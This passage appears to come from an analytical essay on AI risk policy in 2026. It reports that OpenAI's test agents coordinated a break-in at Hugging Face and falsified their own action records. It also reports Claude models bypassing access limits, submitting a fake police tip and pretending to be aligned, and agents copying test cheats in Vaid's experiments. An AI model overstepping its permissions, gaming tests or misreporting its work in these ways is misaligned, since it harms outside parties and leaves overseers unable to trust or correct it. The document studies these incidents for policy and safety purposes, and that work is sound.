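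OpenAI had software that watches its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. People also missed signs. The staff who noticed the message board in May were not the leaders who handled the server failure in July, and those leaders didn't know how significant it was. In his 2022 list of what must go right, Nate Soares had included staff noticing warning signs and getting somebody to act on them.

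### What METR's investigators found

OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

About 1,200 agents used the main message board during the period studied, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They divided up the work, and one agent became a coordinator that sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. A few agents refused to take part, but many joined even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment.

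The agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, because they expected the grader to read them. About 7 percent of the records the investigators evaluated contained some falsification, all small in scale. Oliver Habryka had doubted in 2023 that governments would ever require tests robust to deceptive models. These models tried to deceive a test without anyone asking them to. Their aim was a passing grade, and no one found evidence that they sought power for its own sake.

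OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond the removals noted in the report. The records were so long that the investigators had to use AI agents for much of the reading, though they described the agents as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of its drafting decisions. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that US plane crash investigators get, by law if necessary.

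Experts disagreed about whether the models had "gone rogue." Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that they had not, because they did what OpenAI asked and cheated to do it. Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety organization Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair for behavior so far outside what OpenAI intended, even if the models had no malicious goals of their own. The known damage was limited. The intruders got several credentials and some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models.

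### Hobbhahn's story and Schubert's objection

The break-in resembled one in Hobbhahn's story, where a medical AI hacks a computing cluster and the public soon forgets the incident. Stefan Schubert had objected that people would be much more alarmed.

Schubert was closer to the truth about the alarm. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Within two months, members of Congress had announced a bill that cited it, and it was still influencing regulators in December. One of the investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last such warning people get. The break-in caused this much concern even though it injured nobody, so people would probably not ignore the far more harmful incidents in Hobbhahn's story, such as a virus that killed a thousand people.

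The incident is an imperfect test because some of the attention that followed the break-in would have come anyway. People had other reasons to worry that summer. Anthropic had revealed in April that an unreleased model could find serious security flaws in widely used software, and had warned in June that AI might soon build its own successors.

Other parts of the story, *The next decades might be wild*, have held up better. In it, officials are so busy with scams, lawsuits and privacy problems that they pass no basic legislation. Long-term dangers rarely reach the agenda because voters have more immediate complaints about AI, and any safety law that does pass includes many unrelated provisions. The main bipartisan proposal in Congress in 2026 began as a 269-page draft that covered classroom curriculums and workforce programs as well as the safety of the largest models. Its sponsors then split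 it up, partly because as many as eight committees would have had to consider it.

Hobbhahn's dates for much of this were also too late. In April 2023, he added a note saying that many events he had predicted for the 2030s would probably happen before 2030.

### OpenAI's pause

After the incident, OpenAI stopped running advanced models on its research clusters in ways that could let them execute code or reach the internet, then allowed the work to resume piece by piece. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success) on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

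OpenAI's pause was the first time it had halted any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company said it paused because of the Hugging Face incident and because its coming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, at which OpenAI's own rules committed it to pause. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards did not respond directly to Hugging Face specifically, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. Either way, OpenAI followed a rule it had written in advance, even though this took extra resources. It estimated that the added monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

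The pause was too short to change the race much. OpenAI released Astra within weeks. Anthropic, which had a reputation for being more cautious, said it didn't need to pause because its safeguards were adequate. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) summed up the two companies' positions as "neither is stopping".

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defended the approach, arguing that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than delaying for a fixed period. On that view, a two-week pause could be the right length. But the company decides for itself when it has met the standard, while its competitors keep working. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of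 Life Institute, told Axios that a temporary pause by one company could not keep humans in charge, and that governments had to stop the development of superhuman autonomous systems.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argue that AI may soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

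In the statement, the signers do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they didn't want a pause but did want the ability to have one later, with a neutral party to check that everyone complied (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Zvi Mowshowitz reported 1,224 signers in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

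The signers have real influence over how fast their companies move, so their support means more than a stranger's. But they gave up little by signing, because the request is to a government and takes effect only if rivals are bound too. Some signers wanted more. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that people had to coordinate to slow the race to survive.

Support from company leaders became more explicit in September. On September 12, Amodei published an essay urging a slower pace, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan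 for aligning superintelligence.

Companies' lobbying is a better test of their support for slowing AI development than their essays. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York legislator Alex Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills that would require outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Bores's complaint shows that a company can support slowing down in general while opposing a rule that would bind it now. This doesn't prove bad faith, since a company can want an international agreement and sincerely dislike a particular state bill.

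In early September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter from the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state safety laws. Rather than wait for the federal government to act, they asked the AI companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves and to keep working together until progress on alignment had overtaken progress on capabilities.

### The White House and Congress

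President Trump rejected the executives' appeal within two days. He called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", arguing that China wouldn't. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation.

Later in September, however, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI regulation with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The accord left room for later regulation but relied mostly on measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors.

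The same administration had already intervened when a model alarmed it. Earlier in the summer, Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it. Nolan reports that officials made these decisions with few rules and little transparency. The decisions are among the clearest examples of binding federal action in this period, even though the president opposed a slowdown. They fit Barnett's expectation that governments will act when a new technology frightens them, and his fear that they will act badly. The restrictions covered access to the models but did not stop companies from training stronger ones.

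Congress had several proposals before it by mid-September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the main ones.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status in mid-September |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Republican, and Trahan, Democrat) | Require risk plans, incident reports and outside audits, and let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced July 23, waiting for a committee hearing |
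| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Democrat, and Moran, Republican) | Make developers of advanced AI keep a way to shut their systems down | Introduced July 23 |
| Ban on superintelligence (Sanders, independent, and Casar, Democrat) | Permanently ban its development and deployment | Announced September 3, not yet introduced |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer, Democrat, and Lawler, Republican) | Have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents | Announced September 9, not yet introduced |

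Not all of this was a response to the Hugging Face incident. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that its sponsors had released on June 4, before the break-in. The sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act, however, did name the incident as a reason for the legislation.

In July the House Science Committee approved eleven bills containing most of the rest of that June draft, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Jay Obernolte called the process frustratingly slow. He hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. In October three Democratic senators led by Mark Warner introduced another bill on AI risk. In early December, AP still described federal limits on AI as something for the next Congress to attempt.

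A new federal law might replace existing rules instead of adding to them. The draft federal law would have placed a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI models, and federal rules would have replaced the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Whether that made AI safer would depend on which rules were stricter and who enforced them.

### What voters said

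Polls show widespread concern about AI, but people worry about different things. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults, 77 percent worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos, and 71 percent worried that it would put too many people out of work permanently. Neither worry is about losing control of AI. In an April 2025 Quinnipiac University poll of about 1,500 adults, nearly seven in ten said the government could do more to regulate AI. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most adults think AI is developing too fast.

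People can hold all these views without supporting a particular law or caring more about AI than about food prices. The November 2026 midterm elections are better evidence because voters had to choose. In an exit poll, 56 percent said AI and data centers were at least a major factor in their choice of congressional candidate, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers.

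The exit-poll question combines two subjects, so a voter who was angry about electricity bills and had never heard of Hugging Face could truthfully have given the same answer as one who feared extinction. The ballot measures bind companies, but a developer can build the same data center in another county or country. Enough of these measures may still affect AI risk by slowing the growth of computing power, though most of them have a different purpose.

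Democrats won both houses of Congress, by 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican votes, but even a bill that every Democrat supported would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed it, an override would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Several of the proposals have Republican sponsors, so such support is possible, but the need for it favors bills that require less of the companies. Democrats also disagree among themselves, and some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees.

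### Britain and the European Union

EU law gives regulators stronger powers over AI than US federal law does. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

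The powers may not cover the most worrying cases. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts a company's internal testing beyond the law. OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the attack on Hugging Face, so a law that applied only to products would not have applied to it until it had broken into somebody else's computers.

In a speech on November 30, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might be close to improving itself without human direction. Few heads of government have described the danger so directly. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British law, which a parliamentary committee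 had asked for in September.

### Where Barnett's forecast stands

No federal law yet requires developers to check their most powerful models for deception. Barnett thought such a law was 60 to 90 percent likely before 2035. The FRONTIER Act might come close, since the outside auditors it calls for could choose to test for deception, but they wouldn't have to. California's 2025 law makes developers report some cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls. This is weaker than a duty to look for deception, because a company that doesn't look will probably find fewer cases to report.

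Three years without such a rule is only slight evidence against his forecast. If the chance were the same every year, a 60 percent chance over the eleven years from the end of 2023 would mean about 8 percent a year, and a 90 percent chance would mean about 19 percent a year. At those rates, the chance of seeing no rule by now would be 53 to 78 percent. The election has probably made one more likely in the next few years.

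Barnett's predictions about how the rules would come about have been partly right. He expected researchers to accumulate evidence of deception as models improved, and METR's findings are such evidence. He expected fear of losing control to grow, and by most signs it has. He also expected regulators to tighten the rules as the evidence came in, but regulators in Washington first removed the rules they had, then improvised restrictions on particular models, and left the testing of frontier models for deception mostly to the developers. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with tools. Barnett had this sort of measure in mind, but the company can withdraw it.

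### Waking up, or talking and racing

One argument that society is now taking AI risk seriously is that opinion changed quickly. In 2022 a forecaster could reasonably imagine that people would ignore an AI that hacked another company. In 2026 such an event helped push the heads of four leading AI companies to favor a slower pace, and AI became a major issue in a national election. Barnett never claimed that the response would be immediate, and laws usually take longer than five months to follow a shock. The Congress elected in November does not meet until January 2027.

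Those facts are also consistent with the view that society talked about AI risk but kept racing. OpenAI paused for two weeks and then released a model that it called a generational leap. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone and then judged that it had no need to pause. The executives signed a voluntary accord with a president who thinks the danger is a hoax. On this reading, people make statements when competition prevents them from acting, so more alarm will lead to more statements rather than action.

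So far, the first reading better describes what people feared and said they wanted, while the second better describes how companies developed AI. If the first is right about what comes next, and concern turns into binding action after a delay, 2027 should bring a federal law with real powers or a company that holds back a finished model for months at serious cost. If the second is right, and competition continues to outweigh concern, Congress will probably pass disclosure rules that companies had already accepted, and the pauses will stay short.

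The effect of these responses on the risk is harder to judge. OpenAI's stricter isolation and monitoring probably make another similar break-in less likely. But the models became more capable over the same months, and Nat Purser, of an institute that campaigns for mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee. If passed, the FRONTIER Act would let a commerce secretary suspend a company's work if catastrophe were imminent, but a secretary who agreed with Bessent that America can't pause would be reluctant to use that power.

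## Whether a strong response would be enough

How much any response could help depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. A treaty that bound every leading AI developer would prevent AGI ruin only if it enabled people to solve or avoid the alignment problem. Rob Bensinger would still expect catastrophe after a twenty-year delay. Matthew Barnett, who thinks alignment is probably "somewhat easy", expects much milder rules to be useful.

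### Three levels of difficulty

Alignment may turn out to be ordinary engineering. Developers would find faults in each model, fix them and apply what they learned to the next one, as carmakers do. Mowshowitz lists a version of this view among the common criticisms of slowing AI down: alignment is easy, the market can handle it, and everything is fine so far. If alignment is ordinary engineering, society could treat misalignment much like faults in other risky products, with liability law, incident reports and rules against the most careless companies. It would still have to deal with misuse and the loss of human bargaining power, since obedient AI can cause both.

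Alignment may instead be solvable, but only with years of focused work that companies in a race won't do. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who holds roughly this view, told 80,000 Hours that the work would probably take more than a year. Developers will probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and may have to restart some training runs with a different design. Safety also requires trade-offs, as with seat belts in a car, and developers may have to accept delays. To give them enough time, society would have to slow all the leading developers at once.

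Current methods may be unable to align a superintelligence, however long people refine them. MIRI's view is close to this. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its plan suggested that people might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. If current methods can't work, society would have to stop development until somebody found a different approach, which could take generations.

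A slowdown is valuable mostly in the case where alignment is solvable but needs years of focused work. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that ordinary engineering is enough, a 40 percent chance that alignment needs those years of work, and a 30 percent chance that current methods can't work. With no slowdown, the forecaster puts the probability of ruin in these cases at 5, 70 and 95 percent, or 58 percent overall. If a ten-year slowdown changed the figures to 3, 20 and 90 percent, the total would fall to about 36 percent. Of that 22-point drop, 20 points come from the middle case.

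### Progress on known faults

Developers have become better at removing a fault once they know about it. Anthropic's researchers found that leading models took harmful actions in invented scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. The company then changed its training data and methods. According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onward have stopped blackmailing anyone in these tests and have perfect scores on them. The improvement has lasted through later releases, as someone who expects ordinary engineering to suffice would predict. Anthropic regards the changes as necessary steps but still considers the problem unsolved.

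Researchers following up on the original tests have found other failures. Anthropic's alignment blog describes agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabeled a transcript or coached a person acting for them. In some cases the model pursued a goal that conflicted with the user's instructions, such as protecting another model.

Training can also have effects nobody intended. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to consider harmful goals and pretend to be aligned, although nobody had trained it to deceive. As the headline indicates, strict instructions against cheating made this wider misbehavior more likely. Pessimists can point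 out that a small fault in training spread to the model's general behavior, while optimists can reply that the researchers discovered this in a laboratory, where they could study what made it worse.

### Anthropic's October report

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records for similar behavior and found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had been connected to the internet by mistake. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

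Four cases in 481 million runs is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of those runs gave the model no chance to reach a real system. A useful rate would count only the runs in which it had that chance.

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed a larger group of milder cases, which its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its own tools. Federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic judged the harm minimal.

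In most of these cases, Claude couldn't finish a task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In the best-known case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a homicide while doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions hadn't forbidden submitting forms, and Anthropic thinks it was producing sample text, not trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28.

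Haiku 4.5 was also the first model to score perfectly on the blackmail tests. Its good behavior on those tests therefore didn't ensure good judgment in a quite different situation, though carelessly submitting a form is a much smaller fault than blackmail.

Anthropic's remedies show what ordinary engineering might look like. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that the company cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations and built tools that blocked all the reported behaviors in testing. It is also fixing or removing training tasks that reward a model for getting around restrictions, and extending its alignment training from coding to web search and computer use. So Anthropic has a plausible explanation for some of the behavior and a way to act on it. But it said that alignment training alone may not be enough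 and that it also needs restricted access and constant monitoring, which work best on a system that can't defeat them.

### Cheating that spreads

A model that behaves well alone may behave badly in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, fixed the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

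Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code aimed at particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke the rule to pass the faulty test. In most of the experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, usually marked as accepted or rejected. These are the main results for the OpenAI model that Vaid used most.

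| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the team's record | 4% |
| A cheat in the record, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat in the record after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| A new problem, after seeing an accepted cheat earlier | 70% |
| A new problem, after seeing an empty record earlier | 32% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with a cheating neighbor | 44% |
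| In a network of 256 agents, with no cheating neighbor | 2% |

In teams whose record was still empty, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, with no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents who worked alone and saw that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and didn't see it.

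Catching cheats didn't stop other agents from cheating. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings helped more if they came early. With one cheater in an unmarked record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent, and to 2 after two warnings. But once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

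An accepted cheat made cheating more common in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain this. That would be encouraging, because it would mean Anthropic's training held up under social pressure. But Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

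Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The effect was also sometimes short-lived. Fresh agents that took over with only their predecessors' notes cheated 39 percent of the time, close to the 32 percent rate for agents with no exposure. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. So the experiments don't show that cheating would spread without limit through a company's agents, but they do show that a developer can't predict how thousands of agents will behave together by testing one at a time. This matters for Plan A because it relies on vast numbers of AIs working together.

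### Judging work and producing it

Barnett is optimistic about alignment partly because he thinks judging an AI's work is easier than producing it. For example, someone who could never design a jet engine can still measure how much fuel it burns. If the same is true of AI, people can check and correct a system somewhat more capable than themselves, then use it to help align its successor, and so on, so that they never have to judge a superintelligence without help.

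Vaid's reviewer supports the first step. It ran on the same model as the agents whose code it judged. That model cheated readily when it saw an accepted example, but as a reviewer it recognized nearly every cheat. A model may therefore be better at judging work than at behaving well. The automatic tests accepted every cheat because they checked only whether the code passed.

But a judge has to look in the right place. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. A judge also needs honest evidence, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident looked for ways to falsify the records they expected a grader to read. Kokotajlo thinks alignment will take years mainly because a misaligned AI might hide its failures until it was too late to correct them. Alignment is also harder to measure than an engine's fuel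 use, because it depends partly on what the AI would do in situations that haven't happened yet.

The process also has to work at every step from one generation of AI to the next. If there were eight steps and each were 95 percent reliable, all eight would work about 66 percent of the time. At 99 percent each, they would all work about 92 percent of the time. A later, honest AI might repair an earlier mistake, which would improve these odds. But a misaligned AI assigned to check its successor might approve one that shared its goals.

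### What today's systems can show

Present systems give good evidence about present methods. They show that developers can train away a specific bad behavior, that a fix in one setting may not carry over to another, and that monitoring catches a lot of problems, but sometimes late. This evidence can also refute sweeping claims. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's results are hard to reconcile with the claim that no current method can make a model keep to a rule under pressure.

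Tests of today's models provide much less evidence about systems that could overpower people, because weak systems could mostly behave well at any of the three levels of difficulty. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that current methods could align a superintelligence. They also think today's models would pass a certain safety test 90 percent of the time if the methods could do this, and 70 percent of the time if they couldn't. A pass should then raise their confidence in the methods only from 50 to about 56 percent, while a failure should lower it to 25 percent.

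Not every failure is a reason for pessimism. Ordinary engineering also produces many faults, and a fault that developers understand and remove may leave their overall prospects unchanged. Failures that kept returning in new forms after each repair would be more worrying. Both kinds have occurred since 2025.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for AI 2040, gives several reasons in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why AI may become less aligned as it approaches superintelligence. It will act more independently, scheme more coherently, and have options unlike anything in its training, and it may draw stranger conclusions from what it learned. Alexander still expects these problems to be only partly developed in AI at the level of top human experts, and the AI Futures Project's plan depends heavily on that intermediate stage.

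### Using the time: the delay to 2040

The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. It hopes AI researchers working under guard will have solved alignment by then. Without the delay, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in the project's scenario. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look*, which reported the proposal in July 2026, that delay "gives society more time to prepare and more time to solve the various problems".

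Under Plan A, the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of AI chips, trace the chips that already exist and move them to data centers that both countries could inspect. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Companies would keep developing AI up to a capability limit, which both countries would raise at the same rate. The companies would also have to publish how they train their models, so that outsiders could check their work.

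Everyone would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI reached the level of top human experts. Developers would first assume that their AIs might be misaligned. They would keep them in sealed data centers with network connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, while AIs from rival companies and countries monitored them. Researchers would use these AIs to produce others that were honest and cooperative in most situations. Huge numbers of those would then work on AI designs that people could understand thoroughly, or even prove safe. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue.

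Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could do this alone in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion aligned, human-level AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed could do it in a few years. Three years of that work would amount to 300 billion researcher-years, though that labor would achieve less if the research depended on slow experiments or if people couldn't tell good results from bad ones. He also assumes that the AIs doing the research are already aligned, so the plan requires a partial solution first.

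Plan A argues against going much more slowly, because the agreement would probably weaken with age. Alexander cites the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. The missing 1.5 percent of chips might allow a secret project to build a dangerous AI after somewhat more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let people train such an AI on equipment small enough to hide. And a longer delay prolongs people's exposure to other dangers that AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics.

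Even if Plan A kept AI under control, it would transform society. In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and everyone lives on a payment from the state. Jan Kulveit and colleagues would object that people in that position have lost much of their bargaining power. The plan tries to protect them by spreading AI across many companies and countries and by making public the values that developers give it. Around 2040, governments would hand some of their most dangerous powers, such as control of nuclear weapons, to AIs that researchers were very confident were aligned. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, observes that the scenario seems carefully worded to avoid calling this wise.

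### MIRI's halt

MIRI wants governments to stop AI development well before it reaches the level at which Plan A would pause. Under the agreement it proposes, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI. The restrictions would last until someone could develop superintelligence safely.

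MIRI's researchers acknowledge that a strong response would have considerable drawbacks. The world would give up useful technology, investors would lose money, and the United States would surrender its lead. Inspections might expose secrets, and governments could abuse some of their new powers, though the researchers think the current course carries a greater risk of such abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing to superintelligence is worse.

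| | AI Futures Project's Plan A | MIRI's halt |
|---|---|---|
| How far AI advances before the pause | To the level of top human experts, in the mid-2030s | Little beyond present systems |
| How long the pause lasts | Until about 2040, or longer if alignment is unsolved | Until superintelligence can be developed safely, perhaps generations |
| Who does most of the alignment research | AIs under guard | People |
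| Main weakness | Expert-level AI may be unsafe, or poor at this research | The agreement may not last long enough |

If an agreement has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years but only a 21 percent chance of lasting thirty. With a 2 percent chance of collapse each year, the figures are about 82 and 55 percent. MIRI's proposal therefore requires a much more durable agreement if alignment takes decades. Plan A requires a shorter wait but brings the world close to superintelligence before the hardest work is done, so a collapse in 2036 would be extremely dangerous. Plan A would reduce this danger by having the new data centers destroyed if the deal failed. The United States might build its centers in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's centers without attacking the other's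 territory.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued about both weaknesses. One put the probability of extinction or loss of control at 98 percent if the major laboratories kept advancing. This reader wanted to restrict the publication of new AI research as well as the supply of chips, because somebody might discover a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. A member of the project replied that this secrecy would probably make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks. Someone else preferred to restrict chips very tightly and let algorithms improve, which might gain 15 to 30 years.

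They also disagreed about what people would do with several extra decades. One reader proposed making people more intelligent, by biological or other means, and letting those wiser people decide what to do about AI. The project's member thought it would be almost impossible to raise the whole population's intelligence much within thirty years. Enhanced scientists might also race toward superintelligence faster than ordinary ones. This is a serious problem for a long halt, because the extra time helps only if people do something useful with it.

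The two proposals overlap. *AI 2040* includes a shutdown as an alternative, called Plan S, and a member of the project wrote that it might be better than Plan A. Under either, governments would first have to trace chips and inspect data centers. They could put off the decision about expert-level AI for several years and make it with better evidence about alignment.

### Problems that leaders can't see

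A government might also respond strongly to the wrong problems. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and AI safety, distinguishes problems that company leaders and policymakers can understand from those they are likely to miss. If a problem is legible, they are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow others to, until they believe someone has solved it. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well approve the AI while the problem remains. Dai notes that real problems lie on a scale between the two.

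Dai concludes that solving a highly legible problem may do little good and could even do harm. Suppose an AI has two faults: everyone can see that it sometimes breaks into other computers, but hardly anyone notices that it reasons badly about moral questions that will matter in the long run. If safety researchers fix the break-ins in two years instead of six, leaders approve the AI four years earlier, before philosophers have had time to find the moral fault.

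The argument resembles David Krueger's "ditch of danger", in which partial progress on alignment makes a system attractive to deploy before it is safe. Dai adds that careful leaders could approve a dangerous system even if they sincerely required developers to fix every serious problem they knew about.

Dai's argument assumes that a legible problem holds deployment back, but competition may outweigh it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has said publicly that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Anyone can understand that problem, yet Anthropic continues to build more capable models. OpenAI's pause in 2026 shows that a visible problem can slow a company down, but the pause lasted only two weeks. If leaders will deploy AI despite a known problem, solving that problem is useful. Some research also helps with both legible and illegible problems. A tool that reveals a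 model's hidden motives might reduce break-ins and expose faults that nobody had suspected.

Dai has mixed hopes for the obvious remedy of making more problems visible. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists dangers that Dai has tried to explain over the years, including that attack may be easier than defense in a world with advanced AI. After writing the list, Dai found it hard not to feel some hopelessness about making every problem on it clear to the people who matter. Future AI advisers might help, but many of the problems are philosophical, and Dai worries about how well AI will handle philosophy. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a later interview with Dai, discusses whether AI's wisdom will lag dangerously behind its skill at coding, mathematics and science.

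The distinction affects how much protection different responses offer. A rule that forbids deployment until a model passes certain tests protects only against problems that somebody has thought to test for. Plan A gives people more time to notice other problems, and its publication requirements let more people look. A halt protects even against problems nobody has noticed, for as long as it lasts. But to end either pause safely, someone must judge that no important problem remains, and they could miss an illegible one.

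### MIRI's change of strategy

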